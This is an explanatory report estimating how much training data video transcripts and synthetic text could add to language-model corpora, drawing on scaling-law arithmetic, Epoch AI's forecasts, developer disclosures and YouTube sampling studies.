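# Video and synthetic data as training sources for AI models: how many tokens they hold and whether they can extend scaling

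## Why the supply of training data matters

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the public web, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its predictions. Much of the improvement in these models has come from using more parameters, more text and more computing power. But people write at a limited rate, and training runs have grown much faster than the web has. If usable human text runs out, the two possible substitutes that get the most attention are video, which a model can take in as speech or as pictures, and synthetic data, which a model or program produces instead of a person.

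Video and synthetic data can be compared with text by counting tokens. A token is the piece of data that a model reads at one step, and in English it is about 0.8 of a word. A training corpus is all the data that goes into a model, and its size is measured in tokens. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch. Developers usually remove exact and near copies before training, a step called deduplication, because repeated data can harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports a controlled test in which repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens. At the most damaging repeat count, the largest model ended no better than one trained without repeated documents on about two-thirds of the compute.

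"No better" here refers to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so lower is better. A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of roughly one in seven, on a geometric average.

### The scaling law

Loss falls along a smooth curve as models and corpora grow, and a formula fitted to that curve is a scaling law. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models for it in 2022:

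L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. A/N^a is the loss added when a model is too small to hold all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the loss added when it has seen too little text. A bigger model reduces the second term but not the third.

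*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the constants used below as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The first row is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group trained to test their rule.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Model term | Data term | Predicted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
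| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the last two rows use the same compute, and the one with more text has the lower loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.892, which is higher than the loss in the last row.

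For any compute budget, loss is lowest at about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly changes as budgets grow, because the scaling exponents for parameters and tokens are nearly equal. A hundred times the compute therefore calls for a model ten times larger and a corpus ten times larger. Earlier models were trained on far less data for their size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter. Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on similar compute, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data.

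The formula deserves some caution. Besiroglu and colleagues rebuilt 240 data points from a plot in the original paper and found that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the ratio DeepMind had used. The error came from an optimiser that stopped too early, and their refit brings the ratio back to about 20. Their constant B still has a standard error more than half its size. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible curve-fitting methods describe the same kind of data better, though they give a similar split of compute. The ratio is therefore more reliable than any single loss in the table.

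Developers now train well past the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the cost of training, but developers also pay to run the model, and that cost rises with the number of parameters. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run, and people in the field call such a model overtrained. *Training tokens per parameter*, a dataset from the AI research institute Epoch AI, lists Llama 3-70B at 214, Qwen2.5-32B at 554 and Kimi K2 at 484 per active parameter (Kimi K2 uses only some of its parameters for any given token). According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio in downloadable models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla value.

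Training a smaller model on more text raises the loss only slightly. The formula gives a loss of 1.930 for Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of about 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.920. The formula's constants describe DeepMind's models, not Meta's, so this is only an illustration, but the tradeoff is clear enough. The smaller model is less than a third of the size and its loss is 0.01 higher, but it needs more than three times as much text.

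### How much public text there is

Most of this debate relies on an estimate from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), also from Epoch AI. The paper first uses three quantities to estimate the data stock, which is the total amount of existing text that someone could in principle collect.

The team estimated the number of web pages from Google's index. They picked 100 words whose frequency they knew from a clean sample of the web, looked up how many pages Google listed for each one, and used those counts to estimate the total. The median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. The average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text (6,100 to 8,200), judging by Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages. A token takes up about 4 bytes (2 to 5).

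Multiplying the first two quantities and dividing by the third gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published figure is 510 trillion because Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation over the whole range of each quantity instead of using only the middle values. Its 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of that width comes from uncertainty in the page count. As a check, they also estimated how much text internet users have uploaded over the years, including to private platforms. The result, 3,100 trillion tokens, serves as an upper bound.

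Most of the raw stock is poor training material. Epoch cites a filtering experiment that got its best results after discarding about 90% of a raw web crawl. It estimates that developers can use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without significant harm to the model. It then multiplies the usable stock by 2 to 5 because models can train on good text more than once. Applying the geometric midpoints of these ranges, 20% and a little over 3, to the raw stock of 510 trillion tokens gives roughly 320 trillion. Epoch's own result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

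The figure of 300 trillion tokens represents something like 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, each read about three times. A comparison with video or synthetic data has to apply the same discounts and repetition to those sources, or use the raw stock for both.

On the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training corpora grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. They averaged a projection of this trend with a second one based on expected compute and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In the median projection, demand reaches the data ceiling, the point after which corpora can no longer grow on human text, in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. If developers overtrain models at five times the Chinchilla ratio, the projected date moves up to 2027, and at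 a hundred times the ratio it moves up to 2025.

Because demand for training data grows exponentially, the date when the stock runs out depends only weakly on its size. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months, and a stock ten times larger lasts about two years and eight months longer. The forecast would therefore barely change if Epoch were wrong about the number of web pages by a factor of two. A new source as large as all usable text would also add little time, if corpora keep growing at that rate.

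Epoch AI has revised its forecast of when training text will run out. In 2022, it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on an estimated stock of 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated books and papers, which increased the estimated stock of high-quality text fivefold, and that repeating data did little harm. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, raised the estimated growth rate of training corpora slightly, to 2.7-fold a year, and left the estimated stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. It still projected that text would run out before 2030 on current trends, but with a different emphasis. Epoch expected multimodal and synthetic data to fill the gap, and thought that human-made data might grow more slowly as developers moved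 compute into training models to reason.

Progress could continue for a while after developers reach the ceiling. They could hold the corpus at 300 trillion tokens and keep enlarging the model, which shrinks the model term until nearly all the remaining loss above the floor comes from the data term. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling, but requires two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They think progress could continue this way for three to six years, though more and more slowly. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) asserts, without giving figures, that limited data is "already somewhat reducing the gains" from scaling up this kind of training.

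### What a second reading is worth

The repetition factor in Epoch's estimate is based on *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), which reports results from more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In its best-known comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens repeated four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

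They summarised such results by replacing D in the scaling law with a smaller quantity of effective data:

D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. By this formula, a corpus repeated for three extra epochs is worth about 3.7 times its size, close to the 4 times that the same amount of new data would be worth. With fifteen extra epochs it is worth about 10.5 times its size, and more repetition cannot raise that above 16 times.

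Later work is less optimistic about repeating data. A formula of this shape can flatten out, but it cannot represent repetition making a model worse, which happens in practice. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that each further epoch did more damage than the one before, and that the damage appeared sooner in larger models. They therefore added a penalty to the scaling law that grows with the number of extra epochs and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the 2023 formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven epochs, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model predicted held-out text better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

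Chai and Xiong (2026) made the most direct measurement in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, comparing runs on repeated data with runs of the same model size on fresh data. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

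Those figures allow a rough check on Epoch's factor of 2 to 5. If repeats have half the value of new text, five epochs make a corpus worth about three times its size, and ten epochs make it worth about 5.5 times. Epoch's range therefore holds up quite well, though the top of it is plausible only for heavily overtrained models. However, the main grid of experiments stopped at 361 million parameters, far below the size of a frontier model. When Chai and Xiong held the corpus fixed and enlarged the model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. This trend is a problem for plans to get past the data ceiling by training bigger models on repeated text, although work such as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) looks for better training recipes for that situation.

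### What a replacement would have to supply

Repeating training data can increase the effective supply by a factor of perhaps three to five. Epoch's forecast already includes this one-time gain, so any further increase has to come from new material.

The first dispute is over how many tokens each source holds. For video, the count depends on whether it measures speech or images, and on the rule for converting images into tokens. Epoch's rough total of 1,350 trillion text-token equivalents assumes 30 tokens per second of video. For synthetic data, it is unclear what a total would mean, since a model can keep producing text as long as someone pays for the computing.

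The other dispute is whether a token from either source improves a model as much as a token of new human text. In one encouraging precedent, Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tasks that involved no code. But people write code too, and footage of traffic or a model's paraphrase of an encyclopedia entry may not help as much. The usefulness of each token matters as much as the number of tokens. If a source had ten times as many tokens as the text stock but each was a tenth as useful, it would add the equivalent of one more text stock, which would last less than ten months at the growth rate Epoch assumed.

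## What developers disclose about their training corpora

How much video or synthetic data could add depends on how much data developers already use. Most public figures come from companies that let anyone download their models' weights (the trained parameters). In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria about pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had also published substantial training code and data for 14 of the releases. The other 27 came with little beyond the weights. Developers stated the corpus size for 23 of those 27, but did not break down the corpus for any of them by type of content in enough detail to meet the criterion.

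Disclosure isn't improving. Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with their predecessors and found that the disclosure score fell in 11 cases and rose in only six. DeepSeek, which has some of the largest corpora on record, dropped from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over successive releases. Meta listed the training data sources for its first Llama model and the proportion drawn from each, but gave no equivalent list for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. The scoring was strict, so developers that gave partial information sometimes received a zero.

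OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish corpus sizes for their leading models. Annie Gilbertson, a reporter at Proof News, said in Marketplace's *For data-hungry tech companies, YouTube is a gold mine* (2024) that companies are secretive because good data is a competitive advantage and because some have faced lawsuits after their sources came out. The disclosed figures therefore cover only the more open models, and the best closed models may have used more data.

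### Corpus sizes

Meta's Llama 3 is the usual reference point for corpus size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the largest corpus in the table below, which is three times the size of Llama 3's. The other rows cover Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and the models described in *Kimi K2* (2025), *Kimi K2.5* (2026), *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

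| Model | Year | Training tokens | What the count covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion | Text |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | Text |
| Qwen3-Max | 2025 | 36 trillion | Text |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 15 trillion, on top of Kimi K2's | Text, images and video |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | Text, much of it synthetic |
| JoyAI-LLM Flash | 2026 | 20.7 trillion | Text |
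| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | Text |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 45 trillion | Text and images |

In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA research scientist Tramel (2026) plotted 27 models released by February 2026, including Llama 4 and GLM-5. None exceeded 40 trillion training tokens.

The largest disclosed corpora have grown more slowly than Epoch AI's forecast assumed. They grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, released in April 2024, to 45 trillion for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. At Epoch's growth rates of 2.4-fold to 2.7-fold a year, they would have reached roughly 125 to 165 trillion by then. If corpora kept growing 1.6-fold a year, they would reach Epoch's effective stock of 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2030, rather than in 2028, its median projection.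 This trend is based on only two models, however, and closed developers could have much larger corpora.

The counts are also not strictly comparable, because developers use different tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens). Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers that *Motif 3* uses for comparison. A 20% difference between two rows of the table may therefore be due entirely to the tokenizers.

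DeepSeek's total of 45 trillion tokens also doesn't show how much image data it used. DeepSeek trained on seven tokens of text-only data for each token of multimodal data, or about 39 trillion and 6 trillion tokens. Fewer than 6 trillion tokens represent images, because the multimodal data includes the text of web pages and PDFs that contain pictures. The total also excludes the roughly 47 billion pairs of images and captions that DeepSeek used, before the main run, to train the component that converts images into tokens. DeepSeek shrank those images to at most 224 by 224 pixels and cut them into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes up to 256 squares per image and up to 12 trillion squares in all.

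The figures measure how much data a model processed, so a document processed twice counts twice. DeepSeek assigned epoch counts to its data, and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, capped the epochs for each source in Kimi K2.5. Moonshot also built Kimi K2.5 by continuing to train a nearly finished Kimi K2 on an extended version of the same data. The two runs total about 30 trillion tokens, but the number of unique tokens must be lower. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens equal 15% of Epoch's effective stock, which also allows for repetition.

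### How much of the text is synthetic

Developers use synthetic data in both pretraining and post-training, the later phase that teaches a model to follow instructions, use tools and reason. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens and post-training far fewer, so the amount of synthetic text developers can use in pretraining is what matters for the data ceiling.

The amount of synthetic data in training corpora has grown quickly. According to Tramel, Microsoft trained its small Phi-1 model on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks in 2023. About 40% of the training data for its 2024 successor, Phi-4, was synthetic. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC, a public dataset from the same year, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. For Alibaba's Qwen3, Tramel's slides list only "trillions" of synthetic tokens.

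Trinity Large, from the American company Arcee, has one of the best-documented synthetic shares. According to Arcee's report, the data-curation company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for the model. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web pages, about 1 trillion were multilingual text and 0.8 trillion were code. DatologyAI prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained the model on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If the mixture included all the generated text, it was about 40% synthetic, and the sample contained only about 10 trillion tokens of human text. That is probably less human text than Llama 3 was trained on, although Trinity Large's corpus was larger overall.

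Nearly four-fifths of that synthetic text restates pages that people wrote. The facts in it come mostly from those pages, so the 8 trillion synthetic tokens don't add 8 trillion tokens' worth of new information.

In November 2026, the Institute of Foundation Models used slightly more synthetic data, about 10 trillion pretraining tokens, for the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which are unrelated to Kimi K2. The institute also released the training data, which is rare at this scale, so other researchers can examine what it generated.

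Developers can also acquire synthetic text by reusing another developer's corpus. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus came from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, including later versions of Nemotron-CC. If those versions resemble the original, Motif 3's corpus contains a large amount of NVIDIA's synthetic text, in addition to any that its own developers generated.

DeepSeek, with the largest corpus in the table, has been much warier of synthetic text in pretraining. For V4.1-Flash, it filtered out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations. It regarded such text as "implicit duplication" that mostly restates existing information and may harm a model over a long training run. It also avoided large-scale synthesis for its image data because it judged that the web already supplies enough. But DeepSeek also reports experiments with models that help to improve data, as groundwork for large-scale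 synthetic data.

DeepSeek relies heavily on synthetic data in post-training. It generated tasks, reference solutions and simulated environments for the model to practise in, and it attributed essentially all the gains in that phase to better data and environments of this kind. Moonshot also generated a large amount of tool-use data for Kimi K2's post-training. In pretraining, Moonshot said it wanted the model to learn more from each token, given what *Kimi K2* calls the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data". It also tested rephrased text for pretraining.

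The boundary between pretraining and post-training is becoming less clear. The institute behind *K2-Horizon* added records of models carrying out multi-step tasks while it was still extending the length of text its models could handle, instead of saving them all for post-training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, describes a similar practice, in which data on such tasks made up 15% of one late stage of pretraining and 26% of the last two. Those stages together used only 0.36 trillion of the roughly 8.2 trillion training tokens, so the task data came to around 70 billion tokens, or less than 1% of the whole run.

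These figures don't show that synthetic text made any model better, because developers usually change many things between one model and the next. V4.1-Flash has about a third as many parameters as V4-Pro and comes close to it on many benchmarks, which DeepSeek attributes partly to better data. But DeepSeek also redesigned the architecture, added images and increased the training run from 33 to 45 trillion tokens, so outsiders can't tell how much filtering the generated text helped. To find out, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data.

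### Video in training corpora

Developers disclose even less about video. The clearest figures are in Alibaba's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), about a model that takes in text, sound, pictures and video. Alibaba started from its existing text model Qwen3.5 and trained it further on about 4 trillion tokens:

| Type of data | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Audio | 1.99 trillion |
| Images | 0.95 trillion |
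| Text | 0.92 trillion |
| Video with audio | 0.29 trillion |
| Video | 0.14 trillion |

Video thus supplied about 0.43 trillion tokens, a tenth of the tokens in this stage, even though the model was designed to understand video. At 30 tokens per second, the rate Epoch assumed when estimating the total stock of video, that would be about 4 million hours. The true figure may be quite different, because Alibaba may have used another rate and part of the 0.43 trillion includes sound.

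Moonshot also trained Kimi K2.5 on video, and its report includes a controlled comparison of ways to mix visual data with text. One test model received 10% visual tokens from the start, another received 20% from the halfway point, and a third received 50% over the last fifth of training. The model that started earliest scored best, or within 0.1 points of the best, on all six measures, which included text knowledge and coding. Visual data made up a tenth of each model's tokens overall, so the comparison tested timing. It included no text-only model, so it can't show whether images or video improve a model's language ability. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes only images and text as input, and DeepSeek lists no video among the model's pretraining data.

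Developers have also used video purely as a source of text. According to heise online's *AI companies used subtitles from thousands of YouTube videos for model training*, reports in April 2024 said that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on a million hours of YouTube videos, which it had transcribed automatically. The model in question was GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of the corpus the transcripts made up, but their approximate size is easy to calculate. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech has 9,000 words, or about 11,250 tokens:

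1,000,000 hours × 11,250 tokens per hour ≈ 11 billion tokens

A million hours of speech would yield about 11 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's corpus. A hundred million hours would yield only 1.1 trillion. A million hours could not have done much to relieve a shortage of text, but speech may still have been worth collecting if people explain things aloud that they seldom write down.

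An even smaller known collection, YouTube Subtitles, holds the captions of more than 170,000 videos, including lectures from MIT and Harvard, BBC and Wall Street Journal reports, and 337 videos by the entertainer PewDiePie. It is part of the Pile, an open collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from the nonprofit EleutherAI. If the videos averaged half an hour of speech, their captions would total about a billion tokens, perhaps half a percent of the Pile.

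Gilbertson traced the use of the Pile or its subtitles to Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Salesforce, mostly through the companies' own papers and posts. Anthropic confirmed to Proof News that it had used the Pile, and Salesforce said it had used the data for research. This is good evidence that the companies trained models on the subtitles, but not that the subtitles improved those models, because a developer who downloads the whole Pile gets the subtitles along with everything else.

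### Who can collect video

YouTube's terms of use prohibit automated access to its videos, but in 2020 EleutherAI's founder Sid Black wrote a script that fetched captions through YouTube's API. YouTube had apparently done nothing to stop people from using the script, heise online noted. Anthropic argued that the terms cover direct use of the platform, not the use of a dataset that someone else compiled, and referred questions about any violation to the Pile's creators.

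That argument leaves open the question of copyright, which depends on the people who made the videos as well as on YouTube. None of the creators Gilbertson interviewed had been asked for permission or had given it. Some objected to any such use, while others mainly wanted a choice and perhaps payment. In the interview, which Marketplace ran in July 2024, Gilbertson said that authors had sued over the use of their writing but that the litigation had not yet reached YouTube. Such suits also give companies a reason not to disclose their use of video, so more developers have probably used it than the few disclosed cases suggest.

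Collecting video has also become technically harder. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties facing academic researchers who randomly sample YouTube to measure what is on it. YouTube increasingly slows down or blocks internet addresses that send too many automated queries, which the paper attributes at least partly to companies scraping videos to train AI. YouTube is also moving from a streaming method with easily accessible addresses for video and audio files to one that ties delivery to a viewing session. The open-source downloader yt-dlp, which the researchers depend on, now retrieves data less reliably. Newer versions use extra software to get around the change, but they still fail at times and need constant updates.

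These researchers need only enough videos for a statistical sample, and they don't keep the audio or images. A company that wanted millions of hours would have to send far more requests and download much more data. It could spend more to get around the limits, but that would violate YouTube's terms and increase the risk of a lawsuit. Developers who collected their video before the restrictions tightened have an advantage over those who start now.

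Google has a bigger advantage because it owns YouTube, so it doesn't need to scrape the site or get around its blocks on outsiders. In 2024, heise online reported that it was not known whether Google used YouTube subtitles to train its Gemini models. If video becomes an important source of training data, Google's competitors will have to license it, find it elsewhere or keep working around YouTube's blocks.

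## How many tokens of speech video contains

In June 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that transcribing all of YouTube would do little to relieve a shortage of text. YouTube held about 150 billion minutes of video, but they judged that most of it had little or no usable audio because it consisted of things like music, still images and video game footage. They concluded that the transcripts would contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3, and that deduplication and quality filtering would probably remove "at least another order of magnitude".

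Narayanan and Kapoor did not publish their arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. At 150 words a minute, or 11,250 tokens an hour, 150 billion minutes of nonstop talking would give about 28 trillion tokens, nearly twice Llama 3's corpus. Their conclusion therefore depends on how much of the footage is speech and how much of that is worth keeping.

The correct figure is 150 billion minutes, but in a later podcast about the argument, the interviewer gave it as 150 billion hours. That mistake multiplies the token estimate by 60, to about 1,700 trillion, which is more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of all the raw text on the public web. Uploading 150 billion hours of video would take about 570 years at 500 hours a minute, a rate that YouTube has published.

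### Measuring YouTube from outside

For most of its history, YouTube didn't say how many videos it had. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated the number by trying random video identifiers. Each identifier has 11 characters. The first ten can each take 64 values and the last can take only 16, which makes 2^64 possible identifiers, or about 18.4 quintillion (Zuckerman 2023, *How big is YouTube?*). Multiplying that number by the fraction of random identifiers that lead to a video gives the estimate.

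Almost every guess fails. The team found that YouTube's search engine ignores the difference between upper and lower case, so a single query could test about 32,000 identifiers at once. Even so, the search took months. According to TechSpot, the researchers tried more than 18 trillion addresses and found just over 10,000 videos, or one for every 1.87 billion attempts:

18.4 quintillion addresses ÷ 1.87 billion attempts per video ≈ 9.9 billion videos

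*Dialing for Videos* (McGrady, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that total for the end of 2022. With 10,000 hits, the random sampling error is about 1%. The team also used its sample to validate a faster method from 2011, which searches for identifiers that contain a hyphen. It now uses the faster method for its public dashboard, TubeStats. Both methods find only public videos.

| Date | Public videos | Who estimated it |
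| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2022 | 9.9 billion | Amherst team, random guessing |
| December 2023 | 13.3 billion | Amherst team, TubeStats |
| Mid-2024 | about 15 billion | Amherst team, TubeStats |
| April 2025 | 19.4 billion | Amherst team, TubeStats |
| December 2025 | 29 billion | Omdia |

The April 2025 figure is unusually well supported. YouTube announced for its twentieth anniversary that users had uploaded "over 20 billion" videos. The team reran its scripts the next day and got 19.4 billion. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026), in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, note that YouTube's number may include private and deleted videos, which would explain the small gap.

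The last row comes from the market research firm Omdia, which used its own sampling method. Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) reports Omdia's other main result, that YouTube held 280,000 years of footage.

The amount of speech depends much more on the hours of video than on the number of videos. Zuckerman and McGrady put the mean length at 558 seconds in mid-2024, which implies a total of 2.3 billion hours, or 265,000 years. Omdia's later total is about 2.45 billion hours. These totals are close but hard to reconcile, because the number of videos nearly doubled between the two dates while the footage grew by only 6%. The 14 billion additional videos would have to average 34 seconds each. Omdia found that over 90% of new uploads were Shorts, YouTube's short-form videos, which explains part of this. But if the other tenth averaged even ten minutes,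 they alone would bring the average for all new uploads to at least 60 seconds.

YouTube's published upload rates allow a separate check. YouTube's *Holy Nyans! 60 hours per minute and 4 billion views a day* (2012) gives rates of six hours of video a minute in 2007, 24 in 2010 and 60 by January 2012. The company gave a rate of 100 hours in 2014 and "500+" on its 2021 press page. If the rate grew smoothly between these points and stayed at 500 hours after 2021, people had uploaded roughly 2.3 billion hours by the end of 2025. This estimate is too high because it includes videos that their owners later removed, but too low because "500+" is a minimum.

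Upload rates also help resolve the mismatch between the two footage totals. At 500 hours a minute, people would have added about 390 million hours between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, three times the increase that Omdia's total implies. The true total at the end of 2025 may therefore have been closer to 2.7 billion hours. The difference between 2.3 and 2.7 billion hours hardly matters for a transcript estimate, because the other assumptions are much less certain.

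### From hours to tokens

Here is the estimate using Omdia's total:

- 280,000 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 2.45 billion hours
- 2.45 billion hours × 11,250 tokens an hour ≈ 28 trillion tokens

This is an upper bound because it assumes that someone is talking during every second of YouTube video. If a third of the footage is usable speech, about 9 trillion tokens remain. If developers then keep 10 to 40% after filtering, the range Epoch uses for web text, about 1 to 4 trillion tokens are left.

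The one-third share is an assumption, and measurements are better where they exist. The Amherst team watched and coded 1,000 of its random videos by hand, and the blog Educating Silicon quotes the results. Nearly 97% of videos had some audio, about 41% of those had a soundtrack that was entirely or almost entirely music, and about 54% had spoken language in the first minute. A person talked to the camera in 18% of videos.

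The direct measurement of speech is more reliable than an estimate based on subject matter. Nearly 30% of the coded videos were about video games, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, although uploaders had put only 13% in the gaming category. Another 15% were about music, according to IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube's most secret stats*, and about 16% consisted mainly of still images, according to ATL FM News. The 39% left after subtracting all three groups, as Narayanan and Kapoor's list suggests, is not a good estimate of the share with speech. The groups overlap, because many people upload a song with a still picture, and gaming videos often contain plenty of talk, including players' commentary and friends chatting over open microphones.

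McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025) give a second, indirect measurement in *One Platform, Four Languages*, a later study of language on YouTube. They collected 246,381 random videos and ran the audio through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, which labels each clip with a language and a confidence score. Speakers of English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian then listened to 90 clips per language to find the score above which the label was usually right. Of the 142,120 videos that Whisper assigned to one of the four languages, 68,391 (48%) scored above that threshold. The test counted singing as language, so it probably overstates the amount of speech, but it will also have missed some clips with real speech because of noise or a strong accent.

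The table applies several possible shares to the upper bound of 28 trillion tokens.

| Share of footage that is usable speech | Basis | Transcript tokens | After keeping 10 to 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | Videos in which someone talks to the camera | 5 trillion | 0.5 to 2 trillion |
| 25% | Educating Silicon's judgement | 7 trillion | 0.7 to 2.8 trillion |
| 33% | Assumption in the estimate above | 9 trillion | 0.9 to 3.7 trillion |
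| 54% | Videos with speech in the first minute | 15 trillion | 1.5 to 6 trillion |

The last row is based on the generous assumption that anyone who speaks in the first minute keeps talking without a pause until the end. Even then, the raw transcripts contain only about as many tokens as Llama 3's corpus, and filtering takes them well below that. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds across the whole measured range, though "much less than 15 trillion" overstates the gap in the last row before filtering. Their further tenfold reduction is at the severe end of Epoch's range.

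### The most important assumptions

The assumptions differ a lot in how much they affect the result.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total footage | 2.3 billion hours | 2.7 billion hours | 1.2-fold |
| Speaking rate | 140 words a minute | 150 words a minute | 1.07-fold |
| Words per token | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.07-fold |
| Share of usable speech | 18% | 54% | 3-fold |
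| Share kept after filtering | 10% | 40% | 4-fold |

Using the lowest-yielding value in every row gives 0.4 trillion tokens, and using the highest-yielding gives 7 trillion. The last two rows account for nearly all of that difference.

Both of those rows have a weakness that more sampling of the same kind wouldn't fix. The measured speech shares are shares of videos, but the estimate needs shares of hours. On YouTube these could be very different, because a few long videos hold most of the footage. In the four-language study, English videos had a median length of two minutes and a mean of more than ten. About 12% were longer than 20 minutes. Even if every shorter video were as long as its bracket in the published table allows, that 12% would contain at least 60% of the English footage.

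The number of speech tokens in video depends mainly on how much people talk in videos that last about an hour. Religious services, recorded meetings and lectures are nearly all speech. A music mix may have a spoken introduction and no speech after it, and some game streams are quiet for long stretches. The published hand-coding records only whether someone speaks in the first minute, which is a poor guide to how much speech a three-hour stream contains. Counting transcribed words in a sample weighted by duration would improve the estimate more than any refinement of the number of videos.

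The filtering rate is borrowed from web pages, which have different faults from transcripts. A web crawl is full of menus, advertisements and spam. Transcripts contain few menus, but they have recognition errors, unfinished sentences and duplicates from clips uploaded by many people. The estimate may also count some faults twice, because it discards footage without usable speech before applying a rate designed for unfiltered web text. This would make 1 to 4 trillion tokens slightly too low.

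A developer could also filter by popularity, which would be much stricter. Zuckerman and McGrady report that only 4% of videos have more than 10,000 views. If those videos were of average length and consisted entirely of speech, they would yield about 1.1 trillion tokens. Popular videos are probably longer than average, but they also include a lot of music.

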